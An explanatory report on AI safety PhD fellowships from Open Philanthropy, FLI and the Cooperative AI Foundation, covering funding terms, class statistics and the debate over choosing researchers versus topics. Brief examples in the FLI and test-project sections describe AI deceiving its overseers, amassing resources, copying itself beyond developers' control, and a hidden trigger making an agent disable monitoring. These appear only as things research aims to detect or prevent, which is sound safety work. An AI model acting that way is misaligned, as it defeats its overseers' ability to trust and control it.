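# Doctoral fellowships for AI safety research and the careers of their recipients

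## The fellowships, their funders and their terms

A doctoral fellowship is a grant to a named PhD student that covers some or all of the student's stipend, tuition and research costs, usually for several years. Since 2018 a few philanthropic funders have offered such grants in the hope of producing AI safety researchers, who work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. There are three main programmes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, runs the Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowships. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, runs a fellowship for research on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can cooperate and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

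The three funders have publicly named 81 fellows between them, five of whom held awards from both Open Philanthropy and FLI. As of early December 2026, none is inviting new applications for a fellowship that pays a living stipend and tuition.

### How students pay for a PhD

A PhD in computer science takes about five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain, and few students pay for it themselves. In the United States, the adviser, the professor who supervises the thesis, usually hires the student as a research assistant and pays the tuition and a living stipend out of a research grant. Students also work as teaching assistants, marking assignments and running classes, and universities award some fellowships of their own. Under its 2025 rules, the Cooperative AI Foundation therefore would not pay tuition for students who already had a stipend if their university or supervisor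 would normally cover it.

The source of a doctoral student's funding strongly influences what the student works on. A professor with a grant for medical imaging has promised the funder results on medical imaging, and the research assistants have to produce them. A student in that laboratory might prefer to spend two years on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems robustly try to do what their designers intend. That student needs a professor with a grant for alignment, or money from elsewhere.

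An outside fellowship is funding that a government agency, company or foundation awards to a student. The student can then propose a subject that a professor's grants do not cover, or approach a professor who is interested but has no funds to spare. The fellowship also frees the time that teaching would take. However, a professor must still agree to supervise the work, and the department must accept the thesis.

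Companies offer doctoral fellowships in machine learning that are not specific to safety, and their terms are useful for comparison. For two years, Apple pays tuition and fees, up to $40,000 a year for living costs and $5,000 a year for research travel, according to UC San Diego's *Apple Scholars in AI/ML Fellowship*. A recipient may not hold another full fellowship from industry at the same time. Meta's award also lasts two years, with a stipend of $42,000, and Granted, a grant search service, notes that the company makes no intellectual property claim on the student's research.

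Open Philanthropy began funding PhD students in 2018. It believed that progress in AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had, probably for the better but with significant risks. It wanted to support a small group of promising researchers and build a community around them, with gatherings once or twice a year. That year it also gave about $159,000 over two years to two other students of AI, and it stated its aim for that money more directly. Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships* reproduces text describing it as part of an effort to grow the field of technical AI safety. PhD students were a natural group to start with because many machine learning researchers settle on a subject during the doctorate. Few professors then had grants for safety work, so students who wanted to do it could seldom rely on the usual funding from their supervisors.

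### The three programmes compared

Open Philanthropy's terms below are from its last two application rounds, as described in UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) and Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) terms come from its *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The Cooperative AI Foundation has changed its offer every year, most recently in its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, so its column gives more than one set of terms.

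| | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowships | Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2018 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 | 2025 and 2026; 2027 call open |
| Applicants | More than 180, more than 175, more than 380, then 397; no figure for 2022 | No figure given | 177 for 2025; 240 for 2026 |
| Fellows | 41 | 15 | 16, then 14 |
| Stipend per year | $40,000 | $40,000 in the US, UK and Canada | 2025: up to $40,000; 2026: up to $40,000 for a few; 2027: none |
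| Tuition | Yes | Yes | 2025: yes, where a student owed it; 2027: no |
| Research fund | $10,000 a year | $10,000 | 2027: $7,000 a year for conferences and computing |
| Duration | To the end of the fifth year of the PhD; renewal possible from the last round | Five years; extension possible | 2025 and 2026: up to three years; 2027: one year, extendable |
| Status, December 2026 | No class since 2022 | Not taking applications; under review | Open until 20 December 2026 |

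The Open Philanthropy and FLI stipends look generous for their time compared with the corporate awards. Open Philanthropy was already paying $40,000 in its 2020 round, the most that Apple offers for 2026 to 2028. The larger difference is in length. Five years of funding can cover a whole American PhD, including the early period when the student picks an adviser and a subject, whereas the two-year corporate awards can support a student who is finishing a thesis.

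### Open Philanthropy's five classes

The class sizes and sums in this table come from Open Philanthropy. The acceptance rate is the class size divided by the number of applicants, and the cost per fellow is the sum divided by the class size. Where Open Philanthropy reported "more than" a certain number of applicants, the true acceptance rate is a little lower than the one shown.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows listed | Accepted | Sum committed | Per fellow |
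|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| 2022 | Not given | 11 | Unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| Total | | 41 | | $8,710,000 | $212,000 |

The Open Phil AI Fellowship had more than twice as many applicants for its 2020 class as for the class introduced in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, but the class grew by only two. In 2021 Open Philanthropy accepted about one applicant in 80. Over the four years for which there are figures, it accepted 30 people from at least 1,132 applications, or under 2.7%.

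Some of these sums are uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives four fellows and about $1.0 million in its opening text but includes five biographies. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists five fellows and about $1.3 million for the same class. The $300,000 difference is roughly the value of one fellowship. A recipient may have given up the award after the announcement, and Open Philanthropy may have corrected the text but not the list, though neither funder explains the discrepancy.

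The totals for 2018 also differ. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy warned that all its totals were estimates, because it could not know future tuition or exchange rates. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* gives the same total as Open Philanthropy. Using Good Ventures' figures for both years in which the funders differ would bring the total to $8.9 million and the average to about $217,000, so the discrepancies make little difference overall.

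The cost per fellow was low in 2022 because five of the eleven fellows had also won FLI's fellowship, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. It calls the FLI awards postdoctoral, although all five recipients (Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein) were PhD students. If each of the five counts as half a fellowship, Open Philanthropy paid about $216,000 per full fellowship in 2022 and about $226,000 across all five classes.

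Even that is less than the advertised terms might suggest, since five years of stipend and research money at $50,000 a year come to $250,000 before tuition. The gap is probably because most fellows did not draw five years of support. In the 2020 round, funding ended after the fifth year of the PhD, and most recipients had started their PhDs well before the award. Adam Gleave, of the 2022 class, was a fifth-year student at the University of California, Berkeley when Open Philanthropy announced his. Open Philanthropy's biographies describe only six of the 41 fellows as incoming students. The other 35 had already started a PhD, so they presumably had some way of paying for it. Bergal, who advertised the final round for Open Philanthropy, told students with existing funding that they were welcome to apply if the mission and the community appealed to them.

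The fellows were also concentrated at a few universities. According to the same biographies, twelve were at Berkeley, eleven at Stanford, and four each at MIT and Oxford. Berkeley and Stanford students made up more than half of the programme. Both universities have large AI faculties with plenty of grants to hire research assistants, so for many of these students the realistic alternative to the fellowship was probably a research assistantship in the same department, with less say over the topic. Open Philanthropy asked that fellows be interested in the long-term effects of AI but let them choose their own research.

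Applications for the last class closed on 29 October 2021, and Open Philanthropy's list of the fellowship's grants, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, ends with the 2022 award. No closing notice or public reason for ending the programme has come to light. It seems more likely that Open Philanthropy decided not to open another round than that it formally closed the programme, but the public record does not confirm either.

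The grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, still pays for people to enter the field. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's science faculty, describes a Coefficient Giving call for projects that help new talent into work on the risks of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving also funds individuals who are changing careers. Its examples include a management consultant seeking three months to explore options and a machine learning professor seeking a one-year sabbatical to look for ways into AI safety. Granted reports that graduate students could also apply to its call for technical safety research, starting with a 300-word expression of interest. A PhD student might get money by one of these routes, but none of them replaces the fellowship, which had a yearly class and a standard package of tuition and stipend.

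### The Vitalik Buterin fellowships

FLI opened its first round in the autumn of 2021, for study from 2022, with the same 29 October deadline as Open Philanthropy. The packages were nearly identical, and some students applied for both and won both. FLI defined eligible work more narrowly, as research on "AI existential safety", which aims to prevent an AI catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential. Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding, whereas FLI describes its fellowship as meant for new PhD students who plan to work on the subject, or for current ones who would not otherwise have funding to do so.

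To reach people before they have a place at a university, FLI also refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. Fellows must accept a condition about later jobs at companies racing to build the most capable AI.

FLI lists fifteen PhD fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. It does not give the total cost or the number of applicants, so outsiders cannot calculate an acceptance rate. Fifteen stipends of $40,000 a year for five years come to $3 million, which is a rough minimum for the total cost because it excludes tuition and research funds. Open Philanthropy's half of the five shared awards would reduce FLI's share of the stipends to $2.5 million.

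The money comes from a gift of cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, received a vast quantity of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke currency, that he had not asked for, and he gave a large part of it to FLI. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, reported for the news site CoinDesk that Buterin had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens. FLI sold them for roughly $500 million. The $2.5 million in stipends is 0.5% of that sum, and even with a generous allowance for tuition, the PhD fellowships would be a minor use of the gift.

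Buterin distanced himself from FLI in March 2026. He said he had first backed it for its broad plan against existential risks, but that it had since turned to political and cultural campaigning on AI, which he feared could lead to authoritarian outcomes. According to CoinDesk (2026), he had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public. Some of its recent work had "heartened" him, including a declaration on AI that drew support from across the political spectrum.

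The fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin are on hold. The last call closed on 21 November 2025, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reflects on the programme and reassesses its direction. It has given no date for reopening them. The pause covers all FLI fellowships, including those for postdoctoral researchers, according to the institute's *Fellowships*. FLI's announcement does not mention Buterin's criticism, and any connection between the two would be speculation.

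### The Cooperative AI fellowships

The Cooperative AI Foundation started later and has cut its offer quickly. For its first class, in 2025, it offered to top up a student's income to $40,000 a year, so a student with a $25,000 university stipend would receive $15,000 and one with no stipend would receive the full amount. It also offered to pay any tuition the student owed. In one place the foundation promised to renew the award for the whole PhD, but in another it promised at most three years. In either case, renewal depended on the student continuing to work on cooperative AI.

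That call drew 177 applications, and the Cooperative AI Foundation named sixteen fellows, or 9% (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). A year later it received 240 applications and took fourteen people, just under 6% (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). These rates are higher than Open Philanthropy's, but the comparison is a poor guide to how hard either award was to win, because Open Philanthropy invited anyone working on any AI topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants a research proposal in one specialised area, which must put off many casual applicants.

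By 2026 most fellows no longer received living costs. Everyone in the class got budgets for conferences and computing, but only the "CAIF Scholars", whom the foundation ranked in the top 1% of applicants, could receive up to $40,000 a year, for at most three years. With 240 applicants, that would be two or three people. For the others, the fellowship supplemented existing funding. Annie Ulichney, a statistics student at Berkeley, already had a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Several members of the class had not yet begun a PhD, including a Harvard undergraduate and a master's student in Latvia.

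The call for 2027 drops the remaining stipends, and the foundation says it will pay neither tuition nor living costs. Each fellow will instead get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity (such as exercise or software), small equipment grants, and travel to the foundation's events. The award lasts one year, and fellows can apply to extend it if their work stays on cooperative AI and the foundation still has funding. Candidates must apply by 20 December 2026 and should hear by the end of January.

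This is still a doctoral fellowship in the broad sense, because it covers some of a named student's research costs, but it no longer gives the student the independence that outside fellowships traditionally provide. A student with $7,600 a year still needs an adviser's grant, a teaching post or another fellowship to live on, and whoever provides that will have a say in the research. The money can pay for computing time for a side project, or for a conference trip that the adviser's grant would not cover.

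### Other doctoral schemes

A few other schemes fund PhDs in related subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* is for doctoral students of AI governance between the United States and China. It has the same financial terms as the institute's technical fellowship and is covered by the same pause. The University of Oxford is taking applications for DPhil (Oxford's PhD) studentships in technical AI governance that begin in October 2027. Rotich (2026), in *University of Oxford Technical AI Governance DPhil Studentships 2027*, describes them as combining AI, engineering and public policy.

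## The view that funders should choose researchers and let them choose the research

Open Philanthropy looked for excellent AI researchers who cared about the long-term effects of AI, and let them choose their research. It published a detailed list of the subjects it preferred, but a student could win a fellowship without working on any of them. This approach makes sense if a funder cannot tell years ahead which projects will matter, but it works badly if fellows use the money to continue what they were already doing, as critics predicted they would.

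### The four criteria

Open Philanthropy gave the same four selection criteria when it announced each of its five classes of fellows, and none of these criteria required a safety project. They were academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale impacts central to the fellow's research.

Applicants showed academic excellence through their record, sending a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. A few had already done famous work, including two members of the 2018 class whose achievements had little to do with safety. Noam Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison had helped found the project behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

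Open Philanthropy relied partly on outsiders to judge applicants' technical knowledge. According to *AI Fellowship*, the last version of the programme's web page, two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the applicants' research statements, as did a few machine learning researchers who advised them. Beckstead and Bergal knew the field in broad outline, but Open Philanthropy told applicants not to treat them as experts in any one discipline.

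The two-page research statement also let applicants show careful reasoning. They described the topics that interested them, why they cared about those topics, and how the work related to the risk of a global catastrophe from advanced AI. They could make their case either by planning research that Open Philanthropy already thought valuable or by reasoning well about how other research related to the risks. Open Philanthropy thought a student's motivations and reasoning could be a better guide than the student's immediate plans.

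The only criterion about subject matter was an interest in AI's long-term impacts. Students had to want to make those impacts a central focus, but did not have to be working on them yet. Fellows could also change topics within AI as they saw fit, regardless of what they had proposed in their research statements.

The criterion became stricter over time. In the autumn of 2020, according to UCSB GradPost, the fellowship was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI" if they wanted to make good outcomes more likely from "transformative AI", the programme's term for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The last version of the programme page required an interest in research that makes a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. That version is undated, but it probably describes the final round, which closed in October 2021, because it names Bergal,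 who advertised that round, as one of the two staff readers. Even then, a student with no safety project could win a fellowship by making a compelling case that their future work would reduce the risk.

The same page carries a notice that the fellowship "is on pause until further notice". In the notice, Open Philanthropy gives no reason for the suspension.

### What fellows were free to do

Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a "broad mandate" to think through which kinds of AI research were likely to be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve outcomes from AI.

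The financial terms matched this approach. Fellows could take the money to a new research group or another university, or defer it during an internship. Open Philanthropy did not require internships or restrict where fellows did them, and it placed no intellectual property conditions on the research. If a fellow wanted to leave academia and work independently, Open Philanthropy promised to do its best to continue the support.

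Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to influence one another, in a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". It planned gatherings for the first four classes so that fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers who shared their interests. At least one took place. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky credited Open Philanthropy's operations staff with making it easier to hold events such as a retreat for the AI fellows. Open Philanthropy no longer promised regular gatherings when it announced the 2022 class.

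If the retreats worked as intended, a student who arrived with a general concern about AI and a thesis on another subject would spend several days with people who had thought harder about the risks, and might go home with a different plan. Open Philanthropy has not published an account of the retreats, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

### The topics Open Philanthropy suggested

Open Philanthropy did tell applicants what it found promising, in a long list of sample topics centred on AI alignment that fills the second half of the programme page. Its definition of alignment requires AI systems to keep trying to do what their designers intended even when the systems have become much more capable than those designers across a broad range of tasks. A system that behaves well only because people can still check its work would not meet this definition.

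The condition reflects Open Philanthropy's expectation that AI would eventually become much more capable than any person or group across many tasks. It saw a reasonable chance of this happening within a few decades, and thought AI systems acting for their designers would then probably account for the vast majority of human influence over the world. A gap between what the designers intended and what the systems tried to do could therefore have enormous consequences.

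To turn the forecast into research topics, Open Philanthropy imagined that developers would build these powerful systems with the same general methods they were already using. It then asked how those methods might fail to produce an aligned system, and what research would make that failure less likely. Its technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford contributed topics, as did other researchers interested in alignment. Many of the topics fell into three categories.

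The first category, reward learning, aims to have AI systems learn what people want. Developers usually train a system to maximise a score, which works for an Atari game because the score captures the goal. Most real goals are too complicated to write down. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a system that might commit crimes to maximise the money in a bank account. One alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the goal from human behaviour. But people make mistakes, so the system needs a model of how their actions relate to their values, and a bad model could make the system behave arbitrarily badly. Smitha Milli, of the 2019 class, was working on how to learn what users prefer even when they act irrationally.

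Another option is to have people rate the system's actions and train it to choose ones they would rate highly. Open Philanthropy noted that such ratings are expensive and unreliable, and that people may struggle to judge actions that are much better than any they would have chosen. This last problem gets worse as AI improves.

Reliability research deals with systems that perform well in training and then fail in new situations. A simple case is the adversarial example, an input such as an image that someone has altered to make a model give the wrong answer. Aditi Raghunathan, of the 2018 class, wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable against such attacks. Open Philanthropy thought this kind of work might be useful even without an attacker. For example, a method that protects a model against deliberately corrupted training data might also protect it against accidental errors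 in the data.

Interpretability researchers try to make a model's internal workings understandable to people. If they could inspect the goal a system had learned, they might be able to tell whether that goal would lead to good behaviour before they relied on the system. Ruth Fong, also of the 2018 class, was studying how to explain the internal representations of neural networks.

Open Philanthropy told applicants several times not to limit themselves to its list of topics. It encouraged applications on other topics and expected fellows to find promising directions of their own. It admitted that the papers it cited were probably not the best or most representative, and that they leaned towards recent work, deep learning and authors its staff had talked to. It also said that some work on the listed topics would be irrelevant to alignment.

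### The case for trusting the fellows

These warnings are a good argument for choosing people. If valuable work can fall outside the list, and work on the list can be irrelevant, a funder that selects by topic will reject some valuable projects and fund some irrelevant ones. A student who writes "interpretability" on an application might be planning to find out whether a model has learned a dangerous goal, or to make more attractive visualizations of an image classifier. Open Philanthropy made a similar point in its advice on the research statement, which gave "interpretability" and "generalization" as examples of words that mean different things to different researchers. It asked for details of the problem and the experiments so that it could see what the student cared about.

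The length of a PhD strengthens the argument. Someone who won a fellowship in 2018 could expect to hold it until as late as 2023, and the field changed considerably in that time. The last version of the programme page recommends *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Open Philanthropy described as identifying a novel kind of risk. The paper came out in 2019, after the first class was chosen. By 2022 Johannes Treutlein, an incoming fellow, was already investigating learned optimisation. A 2018 fellow with a broad mandate could have taken up the subject as soon as it appeared, whereas one whose grant was tied to a specific project would have needed the funder's permission.

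Another argument for this view is that few people were working on AI alignment in 2018, so a funder that accepted only committed safety researchers would have had a small pool to choose from. Much of its money might also have gone to people who would have done the work anyway. By considering researchers from across machine learning, Open Philanthropy could hope to find some exceptional people who were not yet working on alignment. Even if only a minority of them moved into alignment, they might bring skills the field lacked, and their standing could encourage colleagues to take the risks seriously.

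This approach requires patience. In an early case for working on AI risk, Open Philanthropy argued that philanthropists are especially well placed to give steady, long-term support while fields and institutions grow. A company must sell products, and the professor with a grant for medical imaging must deliver results, but Open Philanthropy could wait several years to see what its fellows did.

Open Philanthropy did not give all its applicants the same freedom, and was willing to define the research when it wanted particular work done. Beckstead and Bergal, who read the statements for the fellowship, also invited proposals for AI safety work on four technical topics, according to the Alignment Newsletter Podcast. Open Philanthropy's argument for letting researchers choose their work seems to have been mainly about students at the start of their careers.

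### Carey's objection

The weak point in this case is the assumption that fellows will use their freedom to work on something more valuable. Ryan Carey, who worked on existential risk from AI, questioned how Open Philanthropy chose its fellows. He was commenting on Aaron Gertler's *Open Philanthropy* (2020), a May 2020 repost of the funder's annual review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

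Carey thought that the programme gave substantial weight to applicants' supervisors, universities and publications, but very little to the relevance of their work. He had come across only a few papers by the 2018 to 2020 fellows in his own research. Better-informed people had told him that such a programme would probably be unproductive, because excellent researchers in unrelated areas "will tend to accept funding without substantially shifting their research direction". He wrote that he was as keen on academic excellence as almost anyone in AI safety, but that this criticism sounded about right to him and he had not really heard anyone argue the other side.

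The evidence about papers was limited. When Carey wrote, the 2018 class had held its fellowships for about two years, the 2019 class had held them for about one, and the 2020 class had barely started. A student who changed direction after winning a fellowship would need time to publish in the new area.

The argument about incentives is stronger. A student in the second year of a PhD on poker has an adviser who works on games, a half-finished paper and a growing reputation in the subject. Unconditional funding does nothing to weaken these incentives to stay with poker. A funder also cannot easily tell who is sincere, since an able student could write two thoughtful pages about catastrophic risk with no intention of working on it. Sincere students may not switch either, since plenty of people mean to change subjects after the next paper and never do.

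Some of the biographies Open Philanthropy published show why Carey might have been worried. Aidan Gomez, of the 2019 class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, although his biography also mentions the risks of machine learning applications. Cody Coleman, of the 2020 class, was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. If fellows like these did not change direction, Open Philanthropy could have paid for research that made AI more powerful without making it safer.

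### Open Philanthropy's replies

Two days later a user called catherio, almost certainly Catherine Olsson, replied on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Open Philanthropy named Olsson as one of the two grant investigators for the 2020 class. She had many thoughts about the fellowship but preferred to discuss them in conversation rather than in an internet comment, so she offered Carey a call. Briefly, she said he should see the fellowship as "a community, not just individual scholarships handed out", and therefore as a multi-year project that Open Philanthropy was building slowly.

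This answers part of the objection. Carey judged the fellows individually, by the relevance of what each had published so far. If the aim was to build a community, one fellow deeply interested in alignment might persuade three others over several years, and that would not be visible in a count of papers in the second year. But the reply does not explain why a community would change anyone's research if most of its members worked on something else. Carey responded similarly that community effects could still depend on how relevant the members' research interests were, though he was uncertain and looked forward to the results.

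Carey may never have received the fuller explanation. When another forum user asked in September 2020 whether the call had happened, he said it had not. By then Open Philanthropy had opened a separate scheme for people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future, including through AI safety. Carey welcomed it because he expected it to make Open Philanthropy's scholarships overall give more weight to relevance. Open Philanthropy later considered all AI fellowship applicants for this scheme too, so a committed safety student who narrowly missed the fellowship had a second chance at funding.

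Olsson gave a blunter answer in another forum discussion, about whether funders should offer PhD scholarships specifically for AI safety. A user, anon a, had proposed up to three a year, arguing that PhD students need less supervision than master's students or independent researchers, produce work that academics are more likely to respect, and are more likely to stay in AI safety. Anon a also cited the Open Phil fellowship as a sign that funders already thought some early-career safety researchers worth paying for.

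A commenter who signed as Catherine and worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants, again almost certainly Olsson, replied that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". Anon a had also claimed that safety-minded PhD students worldwide were, on average, not much weaker than the groups that funders already supported, because the worldwide pool included those groups. Olsson disagreed, saying that the pool did not include most of the Open Phil fellows. Even if it had, Olsson said, anon a would have needed much more evidence to show that the average student in it was nearly as strong. Olsson added that the reply was not the full case for the fellowship.

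Anon a accepted the correction. If Open Philanthropy did not expect its fellows to work on AI safety, it apparently had a quite different reason for funding them, and a discussion of safety scholarships should leave them out.

Olsson accepted most of Carey's description of the fellows but disagreed about what followed from it. Carey thought the lack of relevant work made the programme a poor investment, whereas Open Philanthropy was deliberately investing in people outside the field. If that was the plan, what the fellows published afterwards is much better evidence of whether it succeeded than their research at the time of the award.

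Another participant suggested that the fellowship might mostly be a way to "buy prestige for safety". On that view, publicly connecting well-regarded young researchers with a funder concerned about AI risk would be useful even if they never worked on the subject. Open Philanthropy did not give this reason on its programme page. The same participant doubted that a scholarship gives a student much freedom, because students usually have to work on something that excites their supervisor to get much support. Anon a's solution was to fund students who had picked supervisors interested in safety, such as Marcus Hutter or Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's fellows could keep their funding if they changed supervisors, but that is a big step for someone halfway through a thesis.

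### How the fellows described their work

The biographies in Open Philanthropy's class announcements give a rough idea of who it was choosing. The table shows how many fellows' biographies use "align", "aligned", "aligning" or "alignment" about AI.

| Class | Fellows | Biographies using the word | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | Smitha Milli |
| 2020 | 10 | 1 | Dan Hendrycks |
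| 2021 | 5 | 1 | Collin Burns |
| 2022 | 11 | 7 | Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Qian Huang, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin, Cassidy Laidlaw, Lauro Langosco |

Only two of the 25 fellows Carey was discussing used the word, which fits his impression that relevance counted for little. Three of the 30 fellows in the first four classes used it, but in 2022 a clear majority did.

FLI shared the cost of five of the 2022 fellows, and four of those five used the word. Three of the six whom Open Philanthropy funded without FLI also used it. One of those three is doubtful, because Huang wrote about aligning machine reasoning with human reasoning, which is different from making an AI system try to do what its designers intend.

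The rise is unlikely to be pure chance if all 41 fellows are included. If the ten biographies that use the word were spread at random across the five classes, seven or more would land in the 2022 class about once in 800 tries. Without the five shared fellows, a result as lopsided as the actual one would occur about once in 22 tries, or about once in five if Huang's biography does not count either. The evidence for a change among fellows funded only by Open Philanthropy is therefore weak, but there is no obvious reason to exclude the shared fellows, since Open Philanthropy chose them too.

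The word "alignment" is also an imperfect sign of what someone worked on. Adam Gleave's 2022 biography does not use it, but describes research on value learning and on checking the reward functions that AI systems learn, both close to the centre of the alignment problem as Open Philanthropy defined it. Open Philanthropy's description of the work of Tan Zhi-Xuan, a 2021 fellow, on inferring human goals and values also omits the word. The term was becoming more common in machine learning during these years, so a student with the same interests was more likely to use it in 2022 than in 2018.

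Counting by subject avoids some of this problem, although it requires more judgement. In the 2018 class, three of the seven biographies (Raghunathan's, Fong's and Felix Berkenkamp's) clearly describe work in one of Open Philanthropy's suggested categories. Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn safely in uncertain environments. In the 2022 class, ten of the eleven do. The exception is the biography of Daniel Kunin, who was building theoretical models of how neural networks learn, though it mentions robustness and could be included on a generous reading. By this measure, the early fellows' work was closer to safety than the word count suggests, but the shift towards safety is still large.

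One explanation is that Open Philanthropy had moved towards Carey's view and was giving more weight to relevance. The stricter wording on the last version of the programme page supports this. But Open Philanthropy announced the 2022 class with the same four criteria as the first, and the applicants had probably changed too. More students were interested in alignment by then, so a panel applying the 2018 standards could have chosen more of them without meaning to.

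## The view that funders should define the research first

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Cooperative AI Foundation both decided what students should work on before choosing them. Under either funder's rules, a good applicant whose project fits should be chosen over a brilliant one whose project doesn't. FLI judges projects by their purpose, and accepts work from any branch of computer science if it could help prevent an existential catastrophe. The Cooperative AI Foundation judges them mainly by subject, so a student can qualify without believing that AI might cause such a catastrophe.

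### FLI's definition

FLI defines AI existential safety research as either research that analyses the danger or technical work that reduces it.

The analytical part covers the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which research would make one less likely. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives two examples. A student might list technical problems and argue that solving them would reduce the risk, or argue that an existing list is misguided. A student might also identify properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe much more or less likely, and find ways to measure them. A test of whether a model can copy itself onto computers its developers do not control would probably qualify. Critics of the field are eligible too, since a thesis arguing that alignment researchers have picked the wrong problems would match FLI's first example.

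The technical part covers research that could, if it succeeded, help humanity reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to "extremely low levels". FLI's examples include giving AI systems objectives that do not encourage them to deceive their overseers or amass resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks. Interpretability and verification count only to the extent that they help researchers analyse whether a system's future behaviour, possibly in unfamiliar situations, could cause an existential catastrophe. FLI puts a similar limit on mathematical frameworks for analysing advanced AI.

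A further example links the two parts. If analysts have identified a problem as important for existential risk, solving it counts, and so does building a benchmark that helps others work on it. FLI therefore does not have to foresee every useful topic, because a student can propose a new one by arguing that it matters. Students whose ideas are promising but hard to explain will struggle to do this.

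The phrase "if successful" makes the definition broad, because it sets no minimum chance of success. A project that is unlikely to succeed but has a clear route to lower risk fits the definition better than a project that is likely to succeed but has no such route.

FLI also lists two kinds of work that do not automatically count. One is preventing harms short of an existential catastrophe. FLI's examples are keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding and keeping recidivism prediction systems, which estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, from discriminating by race. FLI considers this work valuable but outside the scope of the fellowship.

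The other is research that makes AI more competent in general, such as work on better generative models or on agents that can pursue an objective when they see only part of their environment. Poker is such an environment, since players cannot see each other's cards. Noam Brown's poker research and Aidan Gomez's work on scaling up neural networks would therefore have failed FLI's test by default, but both men won Open Philanthropy fellowships.

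FLI will still accept any of this excluded work if the student does it as part of a coherent plan to generalise it and apply it to minimising existential risk. For example, someone studying collision avoidance might argue that a method for proving that a car never enters a dangerous state would also work for much more powerful systems. FLI does not define "coherent", so acceptance depends heavily on how persuasive its reviewers find the plan.

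### Three test projects

Three projects show how much the definition matters. Open Philanthropy did not require a safety project, so the verdict for that funder is whether each project would have helped or hurt an application. All the verdicts are based on the written rules, and a selection panel could have disagreed.

**Certified robustness of image classifiers.** Researchers in certified robustness try to prove that no small change to an image will fool a classifier, meaning that every image within a set distance of the original gets the same label. One method is to calculate the range of values that each layer of the network could produce across all those images. The guarantee holds if the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label.

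This project is verification, which FLI lists, but its guarantee covers only tiny changes to known images. It doesn't show how a powerful system would behave in a new situation, so on its own the project should not qualify. It could qualify if the student had a credible plan to extend the method, perhaps to prove that no hidden trigger in a prompt can make an AI agent disable its monitoring. The project would have met Open Philanthropy's criteria more easily, because robustness was one of the funder's suggested topics and it had funded Aditi Raghunathan, a 2018 fellow, for this type of work.

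Suppose a student working on the interpretability of language models wants to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as false while telling the user it is true. The project meets FLI's criteria because a reliable method would help people detect a system that was deceiving its overseers. It also closely fits Open Philanthropy's suggestions.

A different student might study which words a model relies on to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Both students would call their work interpretability, but the second would need to explain to FLI how the method could reveal dangerous behaviour. Open Philanthropy could still have funded the second student based on their reasoning and future interests.

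**Fairness in multi-stage decisions.** An employer might use software to screen CVs, mark a test and score an interview. If applicants from one group pass each stage at 90% of the rate of another group, they pass all three at only 73% of the other group's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the whole process looks much less fair than any single stage. A student might study how to correct this without collecting much more data.

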